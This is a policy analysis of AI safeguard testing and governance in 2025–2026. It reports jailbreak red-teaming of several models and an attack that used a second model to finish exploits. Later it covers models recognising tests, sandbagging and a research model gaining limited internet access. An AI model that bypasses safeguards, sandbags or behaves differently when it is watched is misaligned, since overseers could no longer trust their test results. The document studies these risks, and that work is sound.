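The word "universal" adds to the confusion because AISI and Anthropic define it differently. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) defines a universal jailbreak as one that works across a range of malicious requests. Anthropic's standard for Fable 5 requires the jailbreak to work on most or all cyber tasks, including long ones. A jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions across several areas of offensive cyber work would come close to meeting the first definition but fall well short of the second.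 AISI did not call its Fable 5 jailbreak universal.

AISI also warned that the time and effort do not measure how robust Fable 5's safeguards are relative to others, and that nobody should compare them directly with its tests of other models. Its findings were interim and came from a compressed testing window, and its staff had to adapt their methods substantially to long tasks with tools, which were new to them. Some of the two days presumably went into building tools, so a second attempt might be quicker. But the attack on longer tasks might have run into further obstacles if testing had continued past two days.

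By 25 November, AISI's blog listed no follow-up on Fable 5's safeguards, so the public doesn't know whether the modified attack ever worked. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. It also reported that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but it didn't say how many hours the researchers spent or how often their attacks succeeded.

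In September, Anthropic said instead that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. The company's example of such a jailbreak is one that is universal, easy to find and easy to turn into an attack on a model that offers high uplift. This is weaker than its June assurance, because a universal jailbreak that only a specialist team could find might not count as critical.

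The safeguards did reasonably well on complete attacks but badly on single answers, measured against Anthropic's own expectation of several days. AISI failed to complete long tasks reliably in a little over two days, and Trajectory Labs needed five days to transfer a single exploit to the launch version. AISI got single answers in less than a day.

### The record across developers

AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested, according to its trends report, which covers models released up to October 2025. The jailbroken models answered forbidden questions about as accurately as a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

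Bypassing safeguards had become slower, at least for some systems. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert bypassed the older system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a public jailbreak. The newer system took more than 7 hours and a new jailbreak, roughly 40 times as much effort, and AISI expected a novice to need far longer.

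Two systems are weak evidence of a trend, and biology is a favourable case for safeguards. AISI notes that biology is one of the most heavily defended areas, and that areas with fewer harmless uses may be easier to defend because developers can block more requests without annoying legitimate users. Cybersecurity has many harmless uses. On one model AISI tested, jailbreaks took much less expert time for requests outside biology than for biology.

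The differences between developers were just as large. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on some recent systems, while others resisted specialists for many hours. AISI found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attacks. Across the models in a public attack contest, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI thinks robustness depends mostly on how much work a developer puts into its defences. If so, a developer can't assume its next model will be safer without that work.

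Open-weight models, whose users can remove most safeguards, fared worst. In October 2026, AISI reported that data filtering, tested on open-weight protein models, removed dangerous abilities and largely preserved useful ones, but that further training might restore the dangerous ones.

In spring 2026, AISI tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 against cyber misuse. According to The Decoder, its experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

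Given AISI's warning about its times, comparing the six hours with the two days on Fable 5 doesn't show that Fable 5 is many times as robust. The scope of the two jailbreaks is a better comparison, though still a rough one because the tasks were different. The GPT-5.5 jailbreak extended to long tasks, while the Fable 5 jailbreak did so only partly at launch.

### The tests of late 2026

OpenAI responded with its own, much larger search. For GPT-5.6, it spent more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years of computing on a single chip, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. It planned to continue the search after release and to reproduce, fix and retest every reported jailbreak.

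GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September 2026, was the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity, so a failure of its safeguards could do more damage. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model had a 91.5% refusal rate on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

This comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage somewhat. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the fixed set of jailbreak prompts came from attacker models instructed to defeat earlier GPT models, so older models were bound to do badly on them. To check that Astra's refusals generalized beyond familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker model not used in Astra's training, and Astra still refused at a high rate.

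The same tests are harsher than real use in another respect, because they target the model without the classifiers that would also check a real user's requests.

A refusal rate per prompt doesn't show how well a model withstands repeated attempts. OpenAI measured this in a second test, in which an attacker could respond to the model's answers and change its approach. The model passed at *n* attempts only if it gave no harmful help in any of them. Astra also did better than its predecessors on this test, against attackers quite different from those in its training. More developers should report results this way, because a determined attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once.

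Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 at about the same time. It first added seven tasks to the automated attacker's set and dropped two, then ran the test eight times on each model. An automated system checked whether each attack had achieved its goal, such as encrypting a victim's files and sending a signal back to the attacker. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5, which is mildly encouraging because Anthropic had also reduced the number of false alarms.

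Trajectory Labs returned for roughly 74 hours of testing and sent more than 6,500 requests, trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws. It never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal jailbreak. It reported 11 possible breaks, which Anthropic reviewed. In one, the model had found and repaired a flaw, which the rules allow. In the other ten, Anthropic concluded that its policy also allows each individual request.

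Yet four of those ten sessions ended with a working exploit. The testers had used a second, less capable model for the decisive steps, so the classifiers had made no mistake under Anthropic's rules. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results unaided, in which case Fable 5.1 added little. This is plausible for well-known flaws such as Log4Shell, the target in one of the four sessions, but Anthropic presents it as an expectation, not a measured result. It would be worth measuring, because whether these four sessions count as failures depends on it.

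The remaining tests of Fable 5.1 found less. 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker called Shade on two sets of tasks that Gray Swan had written independently. One set had 24 scenarios built around a file with a known flaw. Shade got the model to identify flaws and sometimes to demonstrate them, both of which Anthropic permits, but never to write a working exploit. The other set had 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones. Shade got useful answers to two, both dual-use.

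### What a failed attack proves

Tests like these are good evidence of how much work an attack takes and how widely a jailbreak works. Five days of professional work for one Firefox exploit is a substantial effort, and someone who needed exploits for ten different targets might have to put in a similar effort for each. A tester who has found a jailbreak can try it on other tasks and see where it stops working.

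These tests are much weaker evidence that no serious flaw exists. The public bounty drew 100,000 attempts and produced two narrow jailbreaks, while a few specialists at AISI produced a broader one in hours. This is partly because the bounty rewarded only completed tasks, so participants who got forbidden answers to single questions had nothing to submit. But the contrast also suggests that skill matters far more than the number of attempts, and nobody knows how many equally skilled people work for criminal groups or hostile governments. Such attackers would have months to work on a released model, where AISI had days, and they wouldn't report what they found.

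Anthropic accepts that it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. AISI broke every system it tested up to late 2025, and GPT-5.5 after that, so Fable 5 probably has a universal jailbreak too, and finding it probably takes more effort than anyone had reported by September. Fable 5 is still considerably harder to jailbreak than systems that were broken in ten minutes.

A test result also applies only to the version tested. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's cyber classifier in June, after a report by Amazon researchers, and the new version blocks the technique in that report in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how well the classifier handles unreported techniques. Later changes to a classifier can also let an old attack work again. OpenAI retests old jailbreaks on each new model, which catches known problems that return but doesn't detect new ones.

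In some ways, the tests understate the protection. Red-teamers have permission to attack, so they don't risk losing an account or attracting the police. If an ordinary customer set off the classifiers hundreds of times, the developer might well review the stored traffic and cut off access before the attack worked. Most published results cover only blocking during the conversation.

Red-teaming can't show how much harm the safeguards prevent. AISI points out that a model's willingness to answer harmful questions may be a poor guide to risk, because the answers may be wrong or a novice may be unable to use them. An attacker may also switch to another model, as the Trajectory Labs testers did for the steps that Fable 5.1 wouldn't supply, or wait for an open-weight model with similar abilities. In July 2026, AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed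 models released four to seven months earlier.

AISI argues for strong safeguards because they extend the "adaptation buffer", the period between defenders learning that a dangerous ability exists and attackers being able to use it cheaply. Fable 5's safeguards may delay a novice until an open-weight model of similar ability appears, but they may delay an expert team with one target in mind by about a week. The value of the delay depends on how many flaws defenders repair in the meantime.

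## Who checks developers' claims before release?

Most of what the public knows about Fable 5's safeguards comes from Anthropic, which wrote many of the testers' tasks and published most of the results. The results may well be accurate, but a company about to launch a product has an interest in favorable ones. Independent checks have to come from people outside the company, who can examine only what they are given access to.

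### What a useful check needs

Testers need access to the final model and its safeguards. Results from a different model apply only partly to the one being released, which is the weakness of the tests that attacked Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. Testers also need a version without safeguards to measure what the model can do, and the version customers will use to measure the safeguards.

The checker also needs enough time, which conflicts with the need to test the final version. Developers often adjust classifiers until shortly before launch, so testers have the least time with the version that most needs testing. This happened with GPT-5.5, and AISI never managed to check its final safeguards.

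A tester's right to publish matters because a developer that controls publication can leave out bad results. A tester with complete access but no right to publish may help the developer a great deal without informing the public. Someone also needs to be able to delay or change the release in response to a bad result.

### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute has a good record of publishing its findings. In its trends report, it disclosed that it had broken the safeguards of every system it had tested, a result no developer would have chosen to publicize. But the institute can't hold back a release, and it sees new models only when developers agree to share them.

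AISI's access to models before release became less certain on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time AISI had not taken part in pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model.

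Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to ITPro, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this when ITPro's article appeared. AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it hasn't lost access altogether.

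Losing a second team of testers weakens testing, even if the US team is excellent, because different testers try different things. AISI, for example, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that no other tester had reported.

The American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tests by agreement with developers. In spring 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with CAISI since 2024 and renegotiated their agreements. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Its staff can test in classified environments and can presumably draw on knowledge of real attacks that private testers don't have.

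CAISI has good access to the models it tests but publishes little about its findings. For example, the public learned of its favourable opinion of Fable 5's safeguards from Anthropic, with few details. The centre is independent of the companies it tests but not of the administration, and its position is insecure. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that it has no permanent legal standing because Congress had passed none of the bills that would provide it. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job of director after four days, reportedly because White House officials worried about the Anthropic connection.

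Most countries have nothing as developed as either of these institutes. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. It found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

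### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump issued an executive order on 2 June to make federal testing more regular. The White House gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities and to choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

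The agencies had to use the same 60 days to design the voluntary framework, which would provide access to models for up to 30 days before a limited release. Under the framework, a company could also ask whether a model it was developing was covered, and could work with officials to choose the trusted partners who would get the model early.

The definition covers only cyber abilities, so it would exclude a model that was dangerous mainly in biology. The order also has agencies measure what models can do but doesn't mention testing their safeguards. For a model like Fable 5, whose public release depended on its classifiers, a test of ability alone wouldn't show whether those classifiers worked.

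David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser, described an even narrower scope. He said the government would review only models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not incremental new versions, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). He also said the review period had come down from 90 days to 30, so companies could take part without delaying their releases.

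The order sets a maximum of 30 days for review and no minimum. Thirty days is much longer than the two or three days AISI had for its attack on Fable 5, but it is also a large part of the time between products. Anthropic's Mythos line reached version 5 on 9 June, 5.1 on 1 September and 5.2 on 9 November. The gaps were 84 and 69 days, both shorter than a 90-day review would have been.

The order gives the government no power to block a release, and a developer that ignored the framework would break no rule in it. The order also gives developers no enforceable rights, so a company couldn't use it to challenge a review it considered slow or unfair.

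The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outsider able to catch its mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. Adding an assessor would take time, which is scarce in a 30-day review, but it would address the objection without making the tests public.

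### How the government delayed GPT-5.6

The first prominent case came before the framework was ready. OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June 2026, two weeks after the government's order against Anthropic, but at the administration's request it released the model to about 20 customers first.

Accounts differ on how much control officials had over that list. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) describes the customers as approved by the administration. OpenAI's public statement refers only to trusted partners whose participation it had shared with the government. But McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, relays a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". His reported remark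 suggests that OpenAI needed the government's permission and was not just keeping it informed.

OpenAI said that the most capable version, GPT-5.6 Sol, was better at helping people find and repair flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it stayed below the company's own risk threshold. It acknowledged that the model might pose unforeseen risks, especially when combined with other tools. The company complied with the arrangement but objected to it, saying that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders.

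The Commerce Department cleared the wider release after further testing, according to a source cited in Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*. The public got the model on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. In Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Altman says the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" and calls the government's technical abilities impressive.

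If those changes fixed real weaknesses, the review did what a pre-release check should do, with fairly little burden. Altman's remarks don't make clear whether they did, and the changes may have mainly reassured officials.

Critics soon argued that the voluntary system was really a licensing system. In late June, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, cited the loss of Fable 5 and the limits on GPT-5.6 as confirmation of its author's earlier warning. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes much the same case. It argues that the administration had just shown what it could do to a company, so its next request carried an implicit threat. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that appointees were choosing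 who got the newest model without any law or process behind them.

In the administration's favour, it issued no order to OpenAI, and OpenAI described its cooperation as the strongest path to a broad release. The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of a statute. That objection seems to fit how the system worked in practice, since OpenAI wanted an open launch and didn't get one until officials agreed. The review therefore had consequences that the order of 2 June had expressly not provided for. But a check that works through an unspoken threat is hard to predict, and a company on good terms with the administration might have less to fear from it.

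### Anthropic's commitments and the secret framework

Anthropic offered the government more access as part of the announcement that brought Fable 5 back. On 30 June, Anthropic made four commitments:

1. **Early access.** Designated government partners get expanded access before release to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Anthropic's technical staff work alongside the evaluators.
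2. **Information about failures.** The company notifies officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, shares its repairs for independent testing, and lets the government see its threat reports before publication.
3. **Resources for research.** Anthropic sets up teams for shared government priorities and provides computing power for government testing.
4. **A common standard.** The company works with the government and its competitors towards a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

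The promise of early access covers safeguards, which the order of 2 June had left out. But none of the commitments gives officials the right to publish their findings or stop a release.

The administration finished its own framework at about the time the order required. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that a White House official had confirmed it was complete but wouldn't describe the contents. Five weeks later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still confidential and that neither the government nor the companies had to release results or disclose that a review had taken place. OpenAI chose to disclose that it had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, and Altman called the process productive.

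Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found in mid-October that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. Both questions matter in the dispute over AISI's access. A senior US official told Politico that testing in the United States first had been the policy for "every new frontier model that comes out", which is much broader than the step changes Sacks had described. Either the scope had grown since June, or the official was describing a separate rule about foreign testers.

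By December the administration had added an AI accord with the large companies. Its officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December to set dates for carrying it out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor model safety, and will aim to have an independent committee of the board review compliance by 31 January 2027. An outside auditor could be much better than a secret review. But the companies will hire the auditors themselves, so the value of the audits depends largely on whether an auditor can publish a bad report and keep the contract.

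### Private assessors

The most common private checkers are companies, such as Trajectory Labs, that developers hire to attack their safeguards. They find weaknesses, but the developer usually sets the tasks and the time allowed, and decides what to do with the findings.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

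The comparison with banks is only partly apt. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change, and the bank can't end the arrangement if it dislikes a report. METR has neither advantage, but it does have time, because people who stay in the building don't have to fit their work into the last few days before a launch.

OpenAI followed in November with four embedded assessors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, while Apollo is known for testing whether models deceive their users, so the four should at least look for different problems. An agreed scope is still a weaker guarantee than general access, because a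 serious problem may turn up in a part of the company that nobody thought to include.

METR's first major assessment under the new conditions shows what access can add. In July 2026 Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Misalignment here means a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend, as distinct from a user misusing the model. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR agreed with the conclusion as a best guess but had serious doubts about how Anthropic had reached it.

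METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, and it gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. It described the report as far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. It also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

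The doubt about detection is the most serious, because a method that would report low risk in either case provides little reassurance. METR's main reason for agreeing was a judgement only about the models of July, and Anthropic released more capable ones in September and November. Readers also have to trust METR about the withheld examples, though that is still better than having to trust Anthropic about them.

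The table rates each kind of checker on the four requirements. The ratings are judgements based on the arrangements known by early December 2026.

| Checker | Access | Time | Right to publish | Consequences of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Good when invited, but no access to Mythos 5.1 before launch | Weak: a few days on Fable 5's launch version | Good | Weak: no power over releases |
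| CAISI | Good: often includes versions without safeguards | Unclear | Weak: few details reach the public | Partial: no formal power, but officials held up GPT-5.6 |
| Review under the June order | Good for models, unclear for safeguards | Fair: up to 30 days | Weak: no duty to disclose anything | Partial, for the same reason |
| Hired red-teaming companies | Partial: sometimes only a stand-in | Weak to fair: from hours to about ten days | Weak: developers usually report the results | Weak: the developer decides |
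| METR at Anthropic | Good: similar to an employee's | Good: continuing | Good, with narrow redactions | Weak: publicity only |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Partial: within an agreed scope | Probably good: continuing | Fair: redactions and requests for delay | Weak: publicity only |

The evaluators who are freest to publish have no power over a release. A developer might well respond to a damning report by METR, especially if customers read it, but it would not have to. The officials who delayed a release published almost nothing.

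### What the law requires before release

Legislation could make a bad result count, but the laws passed so far mostly require developers to describe their own checks.

The EU's AI Act goes furthest. It requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them, including by attacking them, and to reduce the risks they find. These duties took effect in August 2025. A developer can show that it complies by signing the EU's code of practice, which obliges it to give the EU's AI Office a framework for managing risk and a detailed report on each model. The code also calls for independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

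The model report isn't due until launch, so it can support a later investigation but gives officials little chance to prevent a bad launch. Kwon and Casper also point out that developers must reassess a model when its abilities change materially, but decide for themselves what counts as material. A company that improves a model every few weeks could treat each update as too small to require reassessment.

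California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, including violations of the company's own framework.

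New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law, but it gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California allows 15 days. New York also requires developers to register, which makes it easier to know whom the law covers, while California protects employees who report dangers. Kwon and Casper found that the authorities in both states receive confidential risk summaries but not the underlying test data. Neither law provides a way to verify the summaries independently.

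A developer in California or New York could honestly report weak tests and release the model the same day. A false report would be illegal, but the state might have trouble recognising one. Its best source would probably be a whistleblower, so New York's lack of whistleblower protection is a significant gap.

### What the companies' own frameworks promise

California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so the framework's wording has legal weight. The threat of fines also creates a perverse incentive to write vague promises, which are hard to break.

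In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined how much twelve companies had promised. They worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk. They based 65 weighted criteria on practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, then scored each company on each criterion. They supported every score with quotations from the company's framework and an explanation.

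Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get by matching the group's best practice on every criterion. For example, if one company scored 60% on audits and nothing on risk thresholds, and another did the reverse, each would average 30% with equal weights, but a company that copied both strengths would score 60%. The actual ceiling was 54%, three times the median, so companies could improve a lot by adopting promises that competitors had already made.

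| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, and who checks the decision | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: what the company does to reduce risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: how it looks for risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: how it measures risk and decides what is acceptable | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could improve without new science by appointing a senior risk officer or bringing in internal auditors, as banks do. Yet the median score for having a risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Analysis has the lowest ceiling, probably because nobody yet knows how to measure some of these risks well. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many used words like "severe" without defining them in measurable terms.

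Stelling and colleagues also found that most frameworks leave the most important decisions to the company's discretion. A company "may consider" a pause, or will act "as appropriate", and often nobody has a clear right to stop a release. Several companies measure risk relative to what competitors have already released, so if one lowers its standards, the others can do the same without breaking a promise.

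The researchers scored whether a commitment was present in the text, not its quality or whether the company kept it, so these percentages don't measure how safe the companies are. OpenAI, for example, halted training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access, regardless of what its framework required. Another company might make excellent promises and ignore them. The scoring standard came largely from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, and another group might have chosen different criteria or weights. The scores on audit and risk tolerance would probably stay low even then, because so many companies had written almost nothing about them.

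The frameworks have changed since then, not always for the better. Stelling and colleagues had already found revisions that weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. Without a log of changes, readers can't easily tell whether a company changed a commitment because it learned something or because the commitment became inconvenient.

OpenAI's later changes appear to strengthen its procedures. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is acceptably safe. OpenAI now requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. These reviews answer part of the criticism about vague decision points, and they cover internal use, which most pre-release checks miss. The auditors and board committees promised under the December accord would fill another gap,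 if they appear on schedule. The 2025 scores are therefore out of date for at least some companies. However, OpenAI will still review its own safety cases unless it gives its assessors a say.

### Models that recognise tests

All these checks rely on the assumption that a model behaves in tests much as it will in use. That assumption is getting weaker. Like Mythos 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than earlier models did, according to the company's testing report, which thezvi quotes.

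Tests can understate how often a model misbehaves if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model would take a harmful shortcut in 5% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and never takes the shortcut in those. It would take the shortcut in 5% of the remaining tests, or 0.5% of all tests. Testers' estimate would be a tenth of the true rate, and running more tests of the same kind would only make them more confident in it.

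A model that mentions being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently because of it. Developers often can't tell whether it does, so the trend towards such mentions matters even without proof of deception. Short testing windows probably make tests easier to recognise, because testers with only a few days have to rely on standard scenarios instead of building new ones.

The effect of a model recognising a test depends on what the test is for. Recognition by the main model shouldn't affect a classifier much, because the two are separate systems. Refusal tests are more vulnerable, because a model might be more careful with a dangerous request that looks like a test. A model might also do badly on purpose to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. This would undermine the June order's classified tests, which depend on a model showing its full skill. The effect is greatest on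 tests for misbehaviour by the model itself, where METR already doubted Anthropic's methods.

Testers can try to make their scenarios more realistic, or study the model's internal activity as well as its answers. Assessors inside a company can also examine what the model did when staff used it for ordinary work. The model is much less likely to treat that work as a test, but the records exist only once people have started to rely on the model.

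## What can a government do once a model is out?

No pre-release check in the United States includes a formal power to stop a launch. Governments have stronger tools once a model is public, but legislators wrote most of them for other purposes, such as keeping military technology from rival states or protecting personal data. These tools therefore work much better against some dangers than others.

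| Instrument | Who uses it | What triggers it | Speed | Evidence and appeal | Open weights already published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control letter | US Commerce Department | Risk that foreign military intelligence will use the item | Same day | Evidence can stay secret; limited court review | Probably exempt |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall under the AI Act | European Commission | Breach of the Act or serious systemic risk | Probably months, with a faster route for emergencies | Reasons and a hearing; EU Court of Justice | Binds the developer but can't erase copies |
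| Data-protection order | National privacy regulators | Unlawful use of personal data | Days | Suspicion is enough for a temporary order; national courts | Very little effect |
| National block | Communications ministries and regulators | Usually illegal content | Hours or days | Varies by country | No effect on saved copies |
| Lawsuit | State governments and other plaintiffs | Breach of existing law | Months or years, unless a court grants an emergency order | Proof in open court; full appeals | Binds the developer but can't erase copies |

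### US export controls

The Commerce Department decides which civilian goods, software and technology need a licence before they leave the United States. It usually does this by publishing a general rule, but it can also privately send one company what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which says that the company now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. The letter that Anthropic received on 12 June 2026 was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

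In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an individual licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter needed no public rule or court approval. After sending such a letter, Commerce can grant licences, exempt chosen recipients or drop the requirement. It dropped the requirement for Anthropic in a letter of 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

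Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported attack capabilities give that concern a factual basis, but it finds no precedent for using such a rule against every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

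#### Why access by a foreign national can count as an export

The order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, under the "deemed export" doctrine. If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. For example, a Texas chip designer who shows controlled plans to a visiting engineer from India has exported them to India. US citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

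Applied to an AI model, the doctrine meant that even Anthropic's own foreign employees needed a licence. Greenberg Traurig warns that a customer could also fall under it if a foreign employee uses sales software or coding tools that send requests to a controlled model, even if the customer doesn't know which model is answering.

The doctrine depends on somebody "releasing" technology, and answering a prompt probably doesn't count. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a Fable user never receives the weights, the architecture or the source code. In a 2016 rule, Commerce said that potential access to technology isn't a release. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce also issued three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control, as long as no technology or source code changed hands. A bill before Congress,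 the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce doesn't clearly have that power now.

Commerce's best reply is probably that someone with enough access to a model can make a partial copy of it through distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled person can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison helps Anthropic, but it is imperfect because a distiller can gain much of a model's skill without reconstructing anything inside it.

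The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. That might work for an answer containing part of a weapon design, for example, but Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and named no controlled items.

The case against Commerce's authority over ordinary users therefore looks stronger than the case for it. But Harvard Law Review accepts that giving a foreign national the weights probably is a release. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court on 23 June to strike down the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority. Commerce dropped the licence requirement a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a court to rule.

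#### Evidence, appeal and open weights

Lutnick justified his letter by writing that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. He gave very little evidence and didn't explain what these users could do with Fable that they couldn't do with other models.

In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked the department for the missing technical evaluations, the names of the evaluators, and the criteria for restoring access. They also asked whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets out for emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that there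 had been no interagency review and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026).

A company that receives such a letter can apply for a licence, negotiate or sue. Suing is harder than against most agencies, because the 2018 act exempts export control decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A plaintiff has to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

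Export controls do little about weights that are already public. The regulations exempt widely disseminated software, and according to the Harvard Law Review, even Anthropic could plausibly have claimed that exemption for its hosted models. A model that anyone can download fits the exemption far better. The Commerce Department would have a better chance of stopping weights before publication, but in May 2025 the Trump administration abandoned the rule that would have created a control category for them. The Biden administration had issued it that January.

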